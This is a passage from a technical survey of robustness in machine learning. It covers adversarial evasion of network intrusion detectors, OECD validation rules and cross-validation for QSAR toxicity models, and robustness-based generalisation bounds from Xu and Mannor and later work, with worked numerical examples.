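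An attacker can change each pixel of a photograph separately, but the numbers that describe a flow depend on one another. Bytes per second has to equal total bytes divided by duration. Some combinations of protocol and service are impossible, and the attacker doesn't directly control how the victim's machine replies. *SoK* (2023), a review of attacks on intrusion detectors, adds that the altered traffic must still achieve what the attacker wants. But the change doesn't have to be small, because nobody looks at a flow the way people look at a photograph. An attacker can wait ten times as long between packets if the attack still works.

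elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, distinguish between altering a detector's input numbers and altering the traffic itself. Changing the numbers is easy in an experiment, but a real attacker has to find packets that produce them. Outsiders also can't usually see the detector's verdicts, which many attacks need in order to learn what works. In the researchers' own experiments, regularly retraining the detector on recent data made attacks less effective, even when that data contained no adversarial examples.

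Many published attacks ignore these limits. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) found that most papers on the subject didn't discuss how realistic their attacks were. A later review, *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), found several studies that overlooked the dependencies between features. It lists one attack on CIC-IDS2017 that gave some traffic features negative values.

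In the preprint *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much this matters. They ran seven standard attacks on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, an older traffic dataset, and checked whether each altered record obeyed rules about protocols, services and yes-or-no features. Up to 80.3% of the records broke the rules. The researchers then tested attacks made for that network on seven other models, before and after discarding the invalid records. Against a random forest, one attack's severity score fell from 42.1 to 4.2, while another's fell only from 39.2 to 31.4. Of the 42 scores they report, 41 fell, and the score for one attack on a nearest-neighbours model rose from 35.4 to 44.1. These figures are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that valid inputs "often" make attacks more harmful.

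Zaro's results make the objection look weaker. Between 74% and 93% of his altered flows, depending on the attack and the limit, broke at least one arithmetic relation between features. He then reran most of the attacks, correcting the dependent features after every step. Under the strongest attack at the large limit, the 1D-CNN detected 20.7% of the corrected flows, compared with 18.7% without correction, and the FT-Transformer detected 65.6%, compared with 66.7%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

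The two studies handled invalid records differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Grini and colleagues discarded them, while Zaro made the attack search for valid ones. A real attacker whose first attempt produced impossible traffic would presumably try again, so discarding invalid records probably understates the danger. Zaro's test may overstate the danger, since even a flow with consistent numbers may not correspond to any real sequence of packets.

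The limits also depend on the kind of attack. *FlowerSec*, a study of wireless sensor networks, describes a test in which altered attacks evaded a detector in 80 of 100 cases. In most of the successful attacks, a compromised device dropped packets it should have passed on. None were flooding attacks, because an attacker can hardly disguise a flood without stopping it. The test also let the attacker query the detector repeatedly, which elShehaby and Matrawy consider unrealistic for an outsider.

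A detector may not need to resist such attacks if they are rare enough. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies would do better to keep an accurate model and protect the system around it. They suppose that a fraction $p$ of inputs are adversarial, that all of these fool an ordinary model of accuracy $A$, and that every mistake does equal harm. A robust model is then worth using only if it loses less than $pA$ in accuracy. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are adversarial, the robust model would have to be more than 94.05% accurate. Raff and colleagues accept that the calculation changes when a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake, which is often the case for a missed intrusion.

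## Robustness as cross-validation in the rules for chemical models

Qiu and colleagues called their tomato-leaf network robust based on a ten-fold cross-validation. This usage is official in chemical regulation, where a model is robust if it stays much the same when the modeller removes some of the training data and refits the model.

### Predicting toxicity from structure

A quantitative structure-activity relationship, or QSAR, is a formula or program that predicts a chemical's effects from its molecular structure. The modeller describes each molecule with a few numbers called descriptors, such as how readily it dissolves in fat rather than water, and fits a model that links them to measured results, such as the concentration that kills half the fish in a tank. The term "(Q)SAR" also covers qualitative rules, such as a list of molecular fragments that tend to damage DNA.

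Regulators use these models because they can't test every chemical. The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007) describes tens of thousands of chemicals to assess and a growing shortage of testing resources. (The OECD, or Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a group of mostly rich countries.) Experiments also take time and money, and many kill animals.

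Assessors generally combine model predictions with experimental data, according to the UK Committee on Mutagenicity's *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity*. For impurities in medicines, the international guideline ICH M7 requires two types of model, one built on expert rules and one on statistics.

### The fourth principle

In November 2004, OECD's member countries agreed on what information should accompany a model that a regulator is asked to consider. OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* lists five items:

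1. a defined endpoint, meaning the effect that the model predicts;
2. an unambiguous algorithm;
3. a defined domain of applicability, meaning the kinds of chemical the model can handle;
4. suitable measures of "goodness-of-fit, robustness and predictivity";
5. an explanation of how the chemical produces the effect, where the modeller can give one.

An earlier draft, from a 2002 workshop in Setubal, Portugal, had separate principles for internal and external validation. The 2004 version merges them into the fourth principle, with a note that the distinction should be kept. Goodness-of-fit and robustness are internal, so the modeller can calculate them from the training chemicals. Assessing predictivity requires chemicals that were not used to build the model.

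The 2007 guidance defines robustness as the stability of a model's coefficients, and therefore of its predictions, under the "deletion of one or more chemicals" from the training set. The modeller must refit the model after each deletion. The usual method is cross-validation. Its simplest form, leave-one-out, removes each chemical in turn and predicts it from all the others.

### Three formulas and three chemicals

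For models that predict a number, each part of the fourth principle has its own formula:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}\qquad Q^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_{(i)})^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}\qquad Q^2_{\text{ext}}=1-\frac{\sum_j (y_j-\hat y_j)^2}{\sum_j (y_j-\bar y)^2}$$

$R^2$ measures fit, as it did for the school grades. In $Q^2$, the prediction $\hat y_{(i)}$ comes from a model fitted without chemical $i$. In $Q^2_{\text{ext}}$, the sums run over external test chemicals. All three formulas use the training-set average $\bar y$.

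Three invented chemicals have fat solubilities of 1, 2 and 3 and toxicity scores of 1, 4 and 10. The average score is 5, so the squared deviations from it are 16, 1 and 25, which add up to 42. The best straight line is $\hat y=4.5x-4$. It gives scores of 0.5, 5 and 9.5, with squared errors totalling 1.5, so $R^2=1-1.5/42=0.96$.

When the modeller leaves one chemical out, the new line simply joins the other two.

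| Chemical left out | Slope of the new line | Predicted toxicity | Measured toxicity | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1$ | 6 | −2 | 1 | 9 |
| $x=2$ | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 2.25 |
| $x=3$ | 3 | 7 | 10 | 9 |

The squared errors now add up to 20.25, so $Q^2=1-20.25/42=0.52$. Many modellers accept any $Q^2$ above 0.5, yet the slope varies from 3 to 6 depending on which chemical is left out.

Suppose the modeller then tests two new chemicals with fat solubilities of 1 and 2 and finds toxicities of 3 and 8. The line predicted 0.5 and 5. The squared errors are 6.25 and 9, the squared deviations from the training average are 4 and 9, and $Q^2_{\text{ext}}=1-15.25/13=-0.17$. The training average would have been a better guess than the model. (Three chemicals are of course too few. OECD's rule of thumb is at least five for each descriptor.)

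$Q^2$ is an odd measure of stability, because it also depends on accuracy. A model that gave every chemical the same score, whatever the training data, would be perfectly stable, but its $Q^2$ could not exceed zero. The difference between $R^2$ and $Q^2$ is closer to what the definition describes. OECD reports a proposed limit of 0.3 for this difference in one family of regression models. The three-chemical model, with a difference of 0.45, would exceed that limit.

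### Leaving out more than one

The OECD considers leave-one-out results often too optimistic, because removing one chemical from a large training set hardly changes it. It describes leaving out whole blocks instead, as Qiu and colleagues did with their ten parts.

*On Two Novel Parameters for Validation of Predictive QSAR Models* makes the same complaint more strongly, calling it "highly unsatisfactory" that $Q^2$ approaches $R^2$ as the dataset grows. This is only partly a fault, because the two numbers should converge when the number of descriptors stays fixed and the model overfits less with more chemicals.

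A more serious problem is that chemists tend to make compounds in series, each a slight variation on the last. When one compound is left out, its closest relatives stay in the training set, much as a random split of network traffic leaves near-copies of the test records in training. If the modeller also used all the compounds to choose the descriptors, the compound left out has already influenced the model that predicts it.

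### Shuffling the answers

With hundreds of descriptors to choose from and only a few dozen chemicals, some combination will fit by luck. Response randomisation, also called Y-scrambling, checks for this. The modeller keeps each chemical's descriptors, shuffles the measured toxicities among the chemicals, fits a new model and records its $R^2$ or $Q^2$. After several hundred repetitions, the original model should score well above the models fitted to shuffled data. If it doesn't, the fitting procedure can do about as well on shuffled toxicities as on the real ones. Rademacher complexity, which uses random plus and minus signs, is based on the same idea.

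The three invented chemicals fail badly. Their toxicities can be assigned to them in only six ways. Two of the six give an $R^2$ of 0.96, two give 0.43 and two give 0.11, so a shuffle matches the original $R^2$ a third of the time.

OECD classes this test as a check on robustness too, although it involves no deletion. The guidance also describes adding "artificial noisy variables", which are columns of random numbers offered to the program as candidate descriptors. If the program starts selecting them, the model has grown too large. Despite the name, this does not test stability to noise, because the real descriptors keep their exact values.

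### "Beware of q2!"

By around 2000, many modellers took a leave-one-out $Q^2$ above 0.5 as proof that a model would predict new compounds well. *Beware of q2!* (Golbraikh and Tropsha, 2002) calls this assumption "generally incorrect". Earlier papers had found no link between a high $Q^2$ and good prediction in models based on the three-dimensional shape of molecules. Golbraikh and Tropsha used two-dimensional descriptors, which need only the structural diagram, and a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts a compound's activity from the most similar compounds in the training set. They compared $Q^2$ on the training compounds with accuracy on compounds kept out of training, and again a high $Q^2$ did not ensure good predictions.

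Tropsha (2010) replots the result in slides and reports that only a small fraction of the models with a $Q^2$ above 0.6 could predict external compounds accurately. A modeller who chose one of these models by its $Q^2$ would therefore probably have chosen one that predicted external compounds poorly.

Selection is probably part of the explanation. A program that tries thousands of sets of descriptors and keeps the one with the highest $Q^2$ is using $Q^2$ as a training score, so the chosen set will look better than it is. The same thing happens when a developer tries fifty classifiers on one test set and keeps the best.

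An example in the OECD guidance shows that a bad model can easily pass cross-validation. The model described eleven related compounds using three descriptors, one of which was the square of another. $R^2$ was 0.918, the leave-one-out $Q^2$ was 0.815, and $Q^2$ with two compounds left out at a time was 0.670. All three are well above 0.5, and both values of $Q^2$ are within 0.3 of $R^2$. Yet two earlier analyses had concluded that the model had no predictive power because its descriptors overlapped too much, and a separate test for overlap also rejected it. The drop in $Q^2$ from 0.815 to 0.670 was a warning, but a modeller who reported only the leave-one-out value would have missed it.

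### The case for cross-validation

The OECD accepted the criticism in its 2007 guidance, citing Golbraikh and Tropsha for the view that a high $Q^2$ is necessary but not sufficient. It still recommends external validation to supplement cross-validation, not replace it, because in its view a model that predicts external chemicals well should also be robust. It also warns that external results can be less meaningful than internal ones if the modeller designs the test set carelessly.

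The invented chemicals show how much can depend on a small test set. If the less toxic of the two test chemicals had scored 1 instead of 3, the squared errors would have added up to 9.25 and the squared deviations to 25, and $Q^2_{\text{ext}}$ would have been 0.63 instead of −0.17. Changing that one measurement would have made the model look respectable instead of useless, and toxicity measurements are often uncertain. Cross-validation at least uses every chemical as a test case once.

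OECD therefore prefers to repeat a random split several hundred times and average the results. This is sensible, but it is effectively cross-validation, and it brings back the problem of related compounds on both sides of the split.

For a single split, the guidance recommends choosing the test chemicals so that each is close to at least one training chemical. This is fair if the model will only be used on similar chemicals, but it makes the test easier. Ethier and colleagues did the opposite when they tested their radio model on a town that was not in its training data, and they learned more about how it would perform in a new place.

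Researchers don't agree on how to score an external test either. In *Beware of R2*, Alexander, Tropsha and Winkler (2015) complain that the measures have multiplied and that people use $R^2$ in confusingly different ways. They also find shortcomings in the criteria that Tropsha had proposed with Golbraikh. One source of confusion is that some researchers use $R^2$ to mean the squared correlation between predictions and measurements. If the measured values are 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 11, 12 and 13, the squared correlation is a perfect 1, although every prediction is wrong by 10.

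Applied papers often cite the warning that cross-validation isn't enough, but still call a model robust when it does well in cross-validation. *In silico insights into the design of novel NR2B-selective NMDA receptor antagonists* reports a leave-one-out value of 0.785 for 26 compounds and concludes that the model is "reliable, robust". It then cites Golbraikh and Tropsha's warning as the reason for a randomisation test, which can expose a chance fit but can't show whether the model works on new compounds. *QSAR studies on PIM1 and PIM2 inhibitors using statistical methods* also equates a high $Q^2$ with "good robustness", but follows the warning by testing its models on external compounds.

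### The current framework

OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) turns the 2004 principles into checklists for regulators. Robustness is still part of internal validation, but the framework sets no pass mark for it, because scientists have not agreed on one and the right one depends on the purpose. The framework also has no guidance on measuring external predictivity, for lack of a scientific consensus. It does include a warning about data leakage, in which information from the test chemicals influences the building or choice of the model. The second and latest edition, OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2024), adds a format for reporting results that combine several predictions.

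The main change in the 2023 edition is that regulators should assess each prediction as well as the model, since even a valid model can produce an unacceptable prediction. They check that the input is correct, that the substance falls within the model's domain, that the prediction is reliable and that it suits the regulatory purpose.

A model can also fall short of the OECD principles and still be useful. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a collection of models called ECOSAR to estimate toxicity to aquatic life. A Dutch evaluation found that 96 of ECOSAR's 123 models fell short of the principles, but according to the 2007 guidance, the system as a whole could make accurate and useful predictions.

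### What changes, and what stays fixed

The three measures defined at the start keep the trained model fixed and change only the examples or inputs it receives. Robustness in the OECD's sense concerns how the model itself changes when some of its training data is removed. Learning theorists study a similar property called algorithmic stability.

In practice, this kind of robustness is closest to the generalisation gap. $R^2$ is calculated from errors on the chemicals used to fit the model, and $Q^2$ from errors on chemicals left out, so the difference between them measures overfitting much as the generalisation gap does. But the $Q^2$ errors come from many slightly different models, each fitted with different chemicals left out, and none of these is the model that the regulator will use.

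Cross-validation has a much weaker connection with stability to noise. Suppose a modeller fits a steep line to several hundred chemicals. Removing one chemical would barely move the line, and $Q^2$ could be excellent. If the slope is 50, an error of 0.1 in a new chemical's descriptor shifts its predicted toxicity by 5. Cross-validation would not reveal this, because it uses only the recorded descriptor for each chemical.

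### Why there is no noise or adversarial test

Neither the 2007 guidance nor the 2023 framework includes a test with noisy or adversarial inputs. That seems reasonable for most chemical models. A photograph of a hog still shows a hog when its pixels change slightly, but a molecule with one atom changed is a different substance. A structural formula also has no equivalent of grain or blur. Methanol and ethanol differ by only one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, yet methanol is far more poisonous. A test that rewarded unchanged predictions would favour a model that wrongly predicted the same toxicity for both.

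The argument is weaker for descriptors that come from measurements, such as fat solubility, because measurements have errors. Under the framework, assessors are meant to check that such inputs are reliable, but not to work out how far the prediction would move if an input were slightly wrong. That would take little work and would be a useful test of noise stability for some models.

Chemical models also have potential adversaries, since a company seeking approval for a product benefits from a favourable prediction. It can't alter the molecule without changing the product, but it might choose whichever model, software setting or way of entering a salt gives the result it wants. The framework addresses this by requiring a full description of the input and settings, and by having assessors repeat the prediction where they can.

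An honest company could cause a similar problem by accident. If it runs a million candidate molecules through a toxicity model and develops only those with the lowest predicted toxicity, it will tend to pick molecules whose toxicity the model underestimates. This selects for the model's errors much as a deliberate attack would, and a high $Q^2$ on the training chemicals offers little protection.

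## A theorem linking robustness to the generalisation gap

The tomato-leaf and circuit-board papers treat a small generalisation gap as a sign of robustness without explaining why the two should go together. In *Robustness and Generalization*, Xu and Mannor (2010) proved the converse, that a learning algorithm with a certain kind of robustness has a small gap. The idea is that if a classifier does about as well on a new example as on a similar training example, and most new examples resemble some training example, then it should do about as well on new data as it did in training.

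### Cutting the examples into cells

Write $z$ for a labelled example $(x,y)$ and $\ell(f,z)$ for the loss of $f$ on it. Xu and Mannor call a learning algorithm $(K,\varepsilon)$-robust if one can divide all possible examples into $K$ cells $C_1,\dots,C_K$ so that, for every training example $s$ and every possible example $z$,

$$s,z\in C_i\;\Longrightarrow\;|\ell(f_S,s)-\ell(f_S,z)|\le\varepsilon$$

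Here $f_S$ is the classifier that the algorithm produces from the training set $S$. The cells must be the same for every training set, but $\varepsilon$ may vary with the training set. It limits a difference in loss here, whereas in the formula for the worst alteration it limited the size of the alteration. The definition places no condition on a cell that contains no training example.

Xu and Mannor's main illustration is a large-margin classifier. A classifier has margin $\gamma$ if it gives every input closer than $\gamma$ to a training input the same answer as that training input. This is local adversarial robustness as Zhang and colleagues define it, but only around the training inputs. The cells come from covering the input space with regions less than $\gamma$ across and dividing each region by correct label. Any example that shares a cell with a training example then has the same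 correct label and gets the same answer, so it has the same 0-1 loss and $\varepsilon$ is zero. This holds even if the training example is misclassified, because the classifier then gets everything else in that cell wrong too. With two labels, $K$ is twice the number of regions.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the algorithm is $(K,\varepsilon)$-robust, no loss exceeds $M$, and the $n$ training examples $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are i.i.d. Theorem 3 of the paper states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

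$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,\ell(f_S,z)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\ell(f_S,s_j)\right|\;\le\;\varepsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side is the size of the generalisation gap. On the right, $\varepsilon$ accounts for differences in loss within cells, and the square-root term accounts for the randomness of the training sample.

The proof starts with that luck. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a new example falls in cell $i$, and $n_i$ the number of training examples there. The share $n_i/n$ should be close to $p_i$, and an inequality due to Bretagnolle, Huber and Carol makes this precise:

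$$\Pr\left(\sum_{i=1}^K\left|\frac{n_i}{n}-p_i\right|\ge\lambda\right)\le 2^K e^{-n\lambda^2/2}$$

The factor $2^K$ is the number of possible groups of $K$ cells. The sum of the deviations is twice the largest surplus of training examples in any group. For a single group, the chance of a surplus of at least $\lambda/2$ is at most $e^{-n\lambda^2/2}$, and summing these bounds over all $2^K$ groups gives the inequality. Setting the right side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives the square root in the theorem.

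Next, Xu and Mannor compare both the training loss and the population risk with a mixed average, which takes the average loss on new data in each cell and weights the cells by their training shares $n_i/n$ instead of their true probabilities $p_i$. By the triangle inequality, the gap is at most the distance from the training loss to the mixed average plus the distance from the mixed average to the population risk.

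They then bound each distance. The training loss and the mixed average differ only in the losses within each cell, which robustness keeps within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The mixed average and the population risk differ only in the weights, so the distance between them is at most $M$ times the sum of the deviations. That sum is below $\lambda$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, which completes the proof.

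Invented figures for three cells and ten training examples show the split.

| Cell | True probability | Training examples | Average training loss | Average loss on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The training loss is 0.16, the mixed average is 0.18 and the population risk is 0.23. Differences within cells account for 0.02 of the 0.07 generalisation gap. The other 0.05 arises because the hardest cell supplied one training example instead of the expected two.

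### How many cells the data can support

With losses up to 1, 50,000 training examples and $\delta=0.05$, dividing the space of examples into 1,000 cells adds about 0.17 to $\varepsilon$. Smaller cells usually reduce $\varepsilon$, but more of them are needed to cover the space. Suppose every example consists of three numbers between 0 and 1, and moving each number by at most $w$ changes the loss by at most $w$. Cubic cells of side $w$ then give $\varepsilon=w$.

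| Side of each cube | Cells | $\varepsilon$ | Square-root term | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 125 | 0.20 | 0.06 | **0.26** |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 8,000 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The best of these limits, 26 percentage points, is already weak, and it is for examples with only three inputs. With 20 inputs, cutting the range of each in half and separating two labels gives 2,097,152 cells, and the square-root term rises to about 7.6. Since no loss exceeds 1, the gap can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless, or "vacuous" as learning theorists call it. Getting the term back down to 0.17 would take about 100 million training examples.

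For images, the number of cells is too large for the theorem to be useful. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture gives about $10^{925}$ cells. A margin of 8/255 in the infinity norm requires cutting each range into 32 slices, which gives more than $10^{4{,}600}$ cells.

Neural networks can require even smaller cells. Xu and Mannor show that a small change to the input can grow by a factor of up to $\alpha\beta$ in each layer, where $\alpha$ limits the total size of the weights entering a unit and $\beta$ limits the slope of the unit's response. This factor doesn't depend on the number of units in the layer. For ten layers with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the combined factor is about 1,000, so the cells would have to be less than a thousandth across to keep $\varepsilon$ below 1.

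A smaller difficulty is that the theorem requires $K$ to be fixed in advance, while a developer usually learns a classifier's margin only after training. Xu and Mannor handle this with a version that holds for every $K$ at once. It replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(K(K+1)/\delta)$. With 1,000 cells, this raises the term only from 0.167 to 0.169.

### Counting only the occupied cells

Xu and Mannor suggested that adapting the cells to the data might help, but left this as an open problem. A 2017 paper claimed to weaken the dependence on $K$, but other researchers refuted the claim in 2020 and showed that no improvement is possible for some distributions.

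Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, got around this by making the bound depend on where the training examples happen to fall. Let $T$ be the number of cells that contain at least one of them, and $\zeta$ the largest loss that the trained model can have on any example. The new term is

$$\zeta\left((\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

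$K$ now appears only inside a logarithm. If the 50,000 examples fall in 30 of the 2,097,152 cells, the term is about 0.27 instead of 7.6. However, nobody can calculate the term before collecting the training data.

The gain depends on most of the cells being empty. If the examples occupy all 1,000 cells, the new term is about 1.5, nine times the old one. It is smaller than the old one only when the examples occupy 20 cells or fewer.

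Kawaguchi and colleagues compared $K$ with $T$ on seven image datasets, such as handwritten digits and house numbers, and found $T$ far smaller. But their default cells are a tenth wide in every pixel value, which gives about $10^{3{,}072}$ cells for small colour pictures. Two different photographs almost always differ by more than a tenth in at least one of their 3,072 pixel values, so nearly every picture probably has a cell to itself. With 50,000 pictures in 50,000 cells, the new term is about 14,000, while the old one has more than 1,500 digits. The new bound is therefore much smaller, but both are too large to be useful.

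They also tried coarser cells, compressing each picture at random to three numbers. The roughly 60,000 training pictures occupied fewer than 30 of the resulting 100 cells. They describe their bound as significantly tighter here too. However, for losses up to 1 and 95% confidence, the old term is about 0.05, while the new one is about 0.16 if 29 cells are occupied. The comparison of $T$ with $K$ leaves out the constants and the logarithm. A stronger version of their bound, which uses the average loss in each cell, may do better. Coarse cells also make it harder to keep $\varepsilon$ small, because each cell holds many dissimilar pictures.

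### One mistake is enough

With the 0-1 loss, $\varepsilon$ is either 0 or 1. It is 1 if any cell contains a training example the classifier gets right and a possible example it gets wrong, or the reverse. The bound is then at least 1, however many training examples there are.

Than, Phan and Vu (2024) show in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* that this happens even to the best possible classifier when the classes overlap. Suppose some patients with a given blood reading are ill and others with the same reading are healthy. No classifier that uses only the reading can be right about all of them. Cells may depend on the label, so the ill and the healthy could be placed in separate cells. But Than and colleagues prove that if the classes overlap across a whole range of readings, the best classifier still has $\varepsilon=1$ for any finite division of that range.

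That last claim needs care, because the definition of a cell matters. 

If one cell holds the patients the classifier gets right and another holds those it gets wrong, all losses within a cell are equal and $\varepsilon$ is zero. But drawing such cells requires already knowing the classifier. The problem does arise when the cells are ranges of readings, because each range contains both ill and healthy patients.

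Than and colleagues address this by calculating a separate $\varepsilon_i$ for each occupied cell and averaging them, weighting each by the cell's share $n_i/n$ of the training examples. If the overlap contains 2% of the training examples and the classifier is always right elsewhere, the robustness term falls from 1 to at most 0.02. They also define two looser notions of local robustness. One uses the average difference in loss within a cell instead of the largest, and the other uses only the average loss on new data in the cell, without comparing it with the loss on training examples.

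They calculated all four bounds for 20 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs. They divided the images into 10,000 cells and used 50,000 validation images to estimate what happens inside each cell. The table shows the results for three of the networks at 99% confidence.

| Network | Test error | Bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues | Worst difference per cell | Average difference per cell | Average loss per cell |
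|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 V1 | 0.302 | 1.527 | 1.527 | 0.917 | 0.625 |
| ResNet152 V2 | 0.177 | 1.337 | 1.333 | 0.552 | 0.468 |
| SwinTransformer B V2 | 0.159 | 1.345 | 1.342 | 0.551 | 0.444 |

Weighting the cells made almost no difference when the bound used the worst case, presumably because nearly every cell contains both a right and a wrong answer. The two bounds based on averages are below 1 for all 20 networks.

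Without the allowance for luck, the last column gives 0.310 for ResNet18, close to the test error of 0.302. This match is less impressive than it looks, because the average loss per cell comes from held-out images and is roughly their error rate, reweighted. If nobody had used the 50,000 images to choose the networks, one could do without cells, count the mistakes on those images and add 0.7 percentage points for 99% confidence. This would give a limit of about 0.31 instead of 0.625.

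### A robust program that a tiny change can fool

A program can be robust in Xu and Mannor's sense without resisting changes to its inputs. For example, a program might ignore its training data and label a number between 0 and 1 by whether its sixth decimal digit is odd. Adding a millionth to the input changes its answer. But the program is $(2,0)$-robust, because we can put the examples it gets right in one cell and those it gets wrong in another. With 50,000 training examples, the theorem limits its gap to about 0.013, which is correct because a program fixed in advance has no gap on average.

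The definition concerns altered inputs only when each cell contains inputs close to one another, as with the large-margin classifier. Even then, the margin applies only around training inputs. A network's answers can be stable around training images but unstable around new ones, as happens with some adversarially trained networks.

The theorem also doesn't hold in reverse. A small gap doesn't imply a margin, since the decimal-digit program has no gap and no useful margin. The applied papers would need this converse to justify inferring noise stability from similar training and test errors.

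Xu and Mannor do prove an equivalence, which a reader of the abstract alone could easily mistake for that converse. They show that an algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust". Let $\mathcal{L}(f,t)$ be the average loss of $f$ on a set $t$ of $n$ examples. An algorithm is weakly robust if there are collections $\mathcal{D}_n$ of possible test sets, together containing a fresh test set with probability approaching 1, such that

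$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\;\max_{t\in\mathcal{D}_n}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_S,t)-\mathcal{L}(f_S,S)\big]\le 0$$

In other words, as the training and test sets grow, the average loss on almost any fresh test set is not much above the average training loss. The condition does not involve altered inputs or distances between inputs, and it allows large losses on some examples if the average stays low.

The proof that weak robustness is equivalent to generalisation is short. If almost every test set has an average loss close to the training loss, the population risk is also close to the training loss, because the few exceptions can add only a little when losses are bounded. Conversely, if an algorithm isn't weakly robust, there continue to be test sets whose average loss exceeds the training loss by some fixed amount. The average loss over a large test set is close to the population risk, so the generalisation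 gap persists. Xu and Mannor conclude that robustness is "a fundamental property for learning algorithms to work", which is true of weak robustness but would be badly misleading about resistance to noise or attack.

The theorem also doesn't cover distribution shift. Xu and Mannor extend it to data in which each example depends on the one before, but when training and test data come from different sources, they only conjecture that a similar bound holds, with an extra term for the difference. The theorem therefore would not have helped predict how the grade model would perform at another school.

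### Changing the training set instead

OECD's robustness, in which the modeller deletes chemicals and refits, is closer to algorithmic stability. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff gave the best-known version in 2002. An algorithm has uniform stability $\beta$ if, for every training set $S$, every example $i$ in it and every possible example $z$,

$$|\ell(f_S,z)-\ell(f_{S\setminus i},z)|\le\beta$$

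where $f_{S\setminus i}$ is the model fitted without example $i$. Here the example $z$ stays fixed and the model changes, while Xu and Mannor keep the model fixed and compare two examples.

Stability also limits the generalisation gap. The loss on an example left out of training is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data. If adding that example to the training set barely changes the loss on it, the training loss can't be much lower than the loss on new data. $Q^2$ relies on the same idea but uses only one training set. Uniform stability has to hold for every training set and every new example, so showing it requires a proof.

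For ridge regression with one input between 0 and 1 and outcomes between 0 and $B$, Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that $\beta$ is at most $2B^2/(\lambda n)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. With $B=1$, $\lambda=0.1$ and 1,000 training examples, deleting one of them changes the loss on any example by at most 0.02. This bound depends on the largest possible outcome, so rare outliers make it loose. Kawaguchi and colleagues show that their bound can be much tighter in such a case, because rare outliers occupy few cells.

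Lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, is robust in Xu and Mannor's sense but not uniformly stable. If two input columns are nearly interchangeable in the training data, lasso may use one and drop the other, and deleting a single training example can make it switch. The predictions then change for any new case in which the two columns differ.

### Training with noise

Noise stability is more directly connected to overfitting when the network is trained with noise. Experiments had already shown that adding random noise to a network's training inputs can improve its performance on new examples. Bishop (1995) explained this result in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* by showing that small input noise has nearly the same effect as adding a penalty to the training loss for steep slopes in the network's output. Such penalties, known as regularisation,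 discourage complicated models.

A straight line through the origin, $\hat y=wx$, shows the mechanism. If the noise $\xi$ has an average of zero and a variance of $\eta^2$, the average squared error on a noisy input is

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big(w(x+\xi)-y\big)^2=(wx-y)^2+\eta^2w^2$$

The term $\eta^2w^2$ is the ridge regression penalty. For the toxicity model with a slope of 50, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 25 to the squared error of every chemical. Training on noisy descriptors would therefore produce a flatter line if the data allowed one.

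For a curved function, Bishop approximates the output near each input by its slope and curvature there, and then averages over the noise. The slope contributes a penalty as before. The curvature contributes a second term, multiplied by the difference between the network's output and the correct value. This term can be negative, so a program that minimised it directly could run into trouble. Bishop shows that it can be dropped. At the minimum, the network's output is almost exactly the average correct value for each input, so the positive and negative differences cancel. What remains is the ordinary squared error plus

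$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\;\mathbb{E}_x\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

for a network with one output, where the ordinary error carries the same factor of one half.

The result holds when the noise is small, the dataset is large and the network is flexible enough to represent that average. Overfitting is also least severe with large datasets. The penalty improves predictions only if the true relationship is fairly smooth, since too strong a penalty smooths out real detail as well as accidental detail.

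The same penalty also reduces the effect of small adversarial alterations, because the sum of squared slopes equals the square of the steepest slope in any direction. Halving every slope halves the effect of both small random noise and a small worst-case change, so the worst-case change still has about $\sqrt d$ times the effect of random noise of the same size. This fits the review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, which reports that most networks in practical use withstand random noise of very large variance, yet a tiny alteration to virtually any input can fool them.

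Xu and Mannor mention a worst-case counterpart to Bishop's result. Lasso and the support vector machine, a large-margin classifier trained with the hinge loss, both minimise the training loss under the worst permitted change to the training inputs. Their penalties on large weights have the same effect as an adversary who chooses that change.

### Predicting the gap from a trained network

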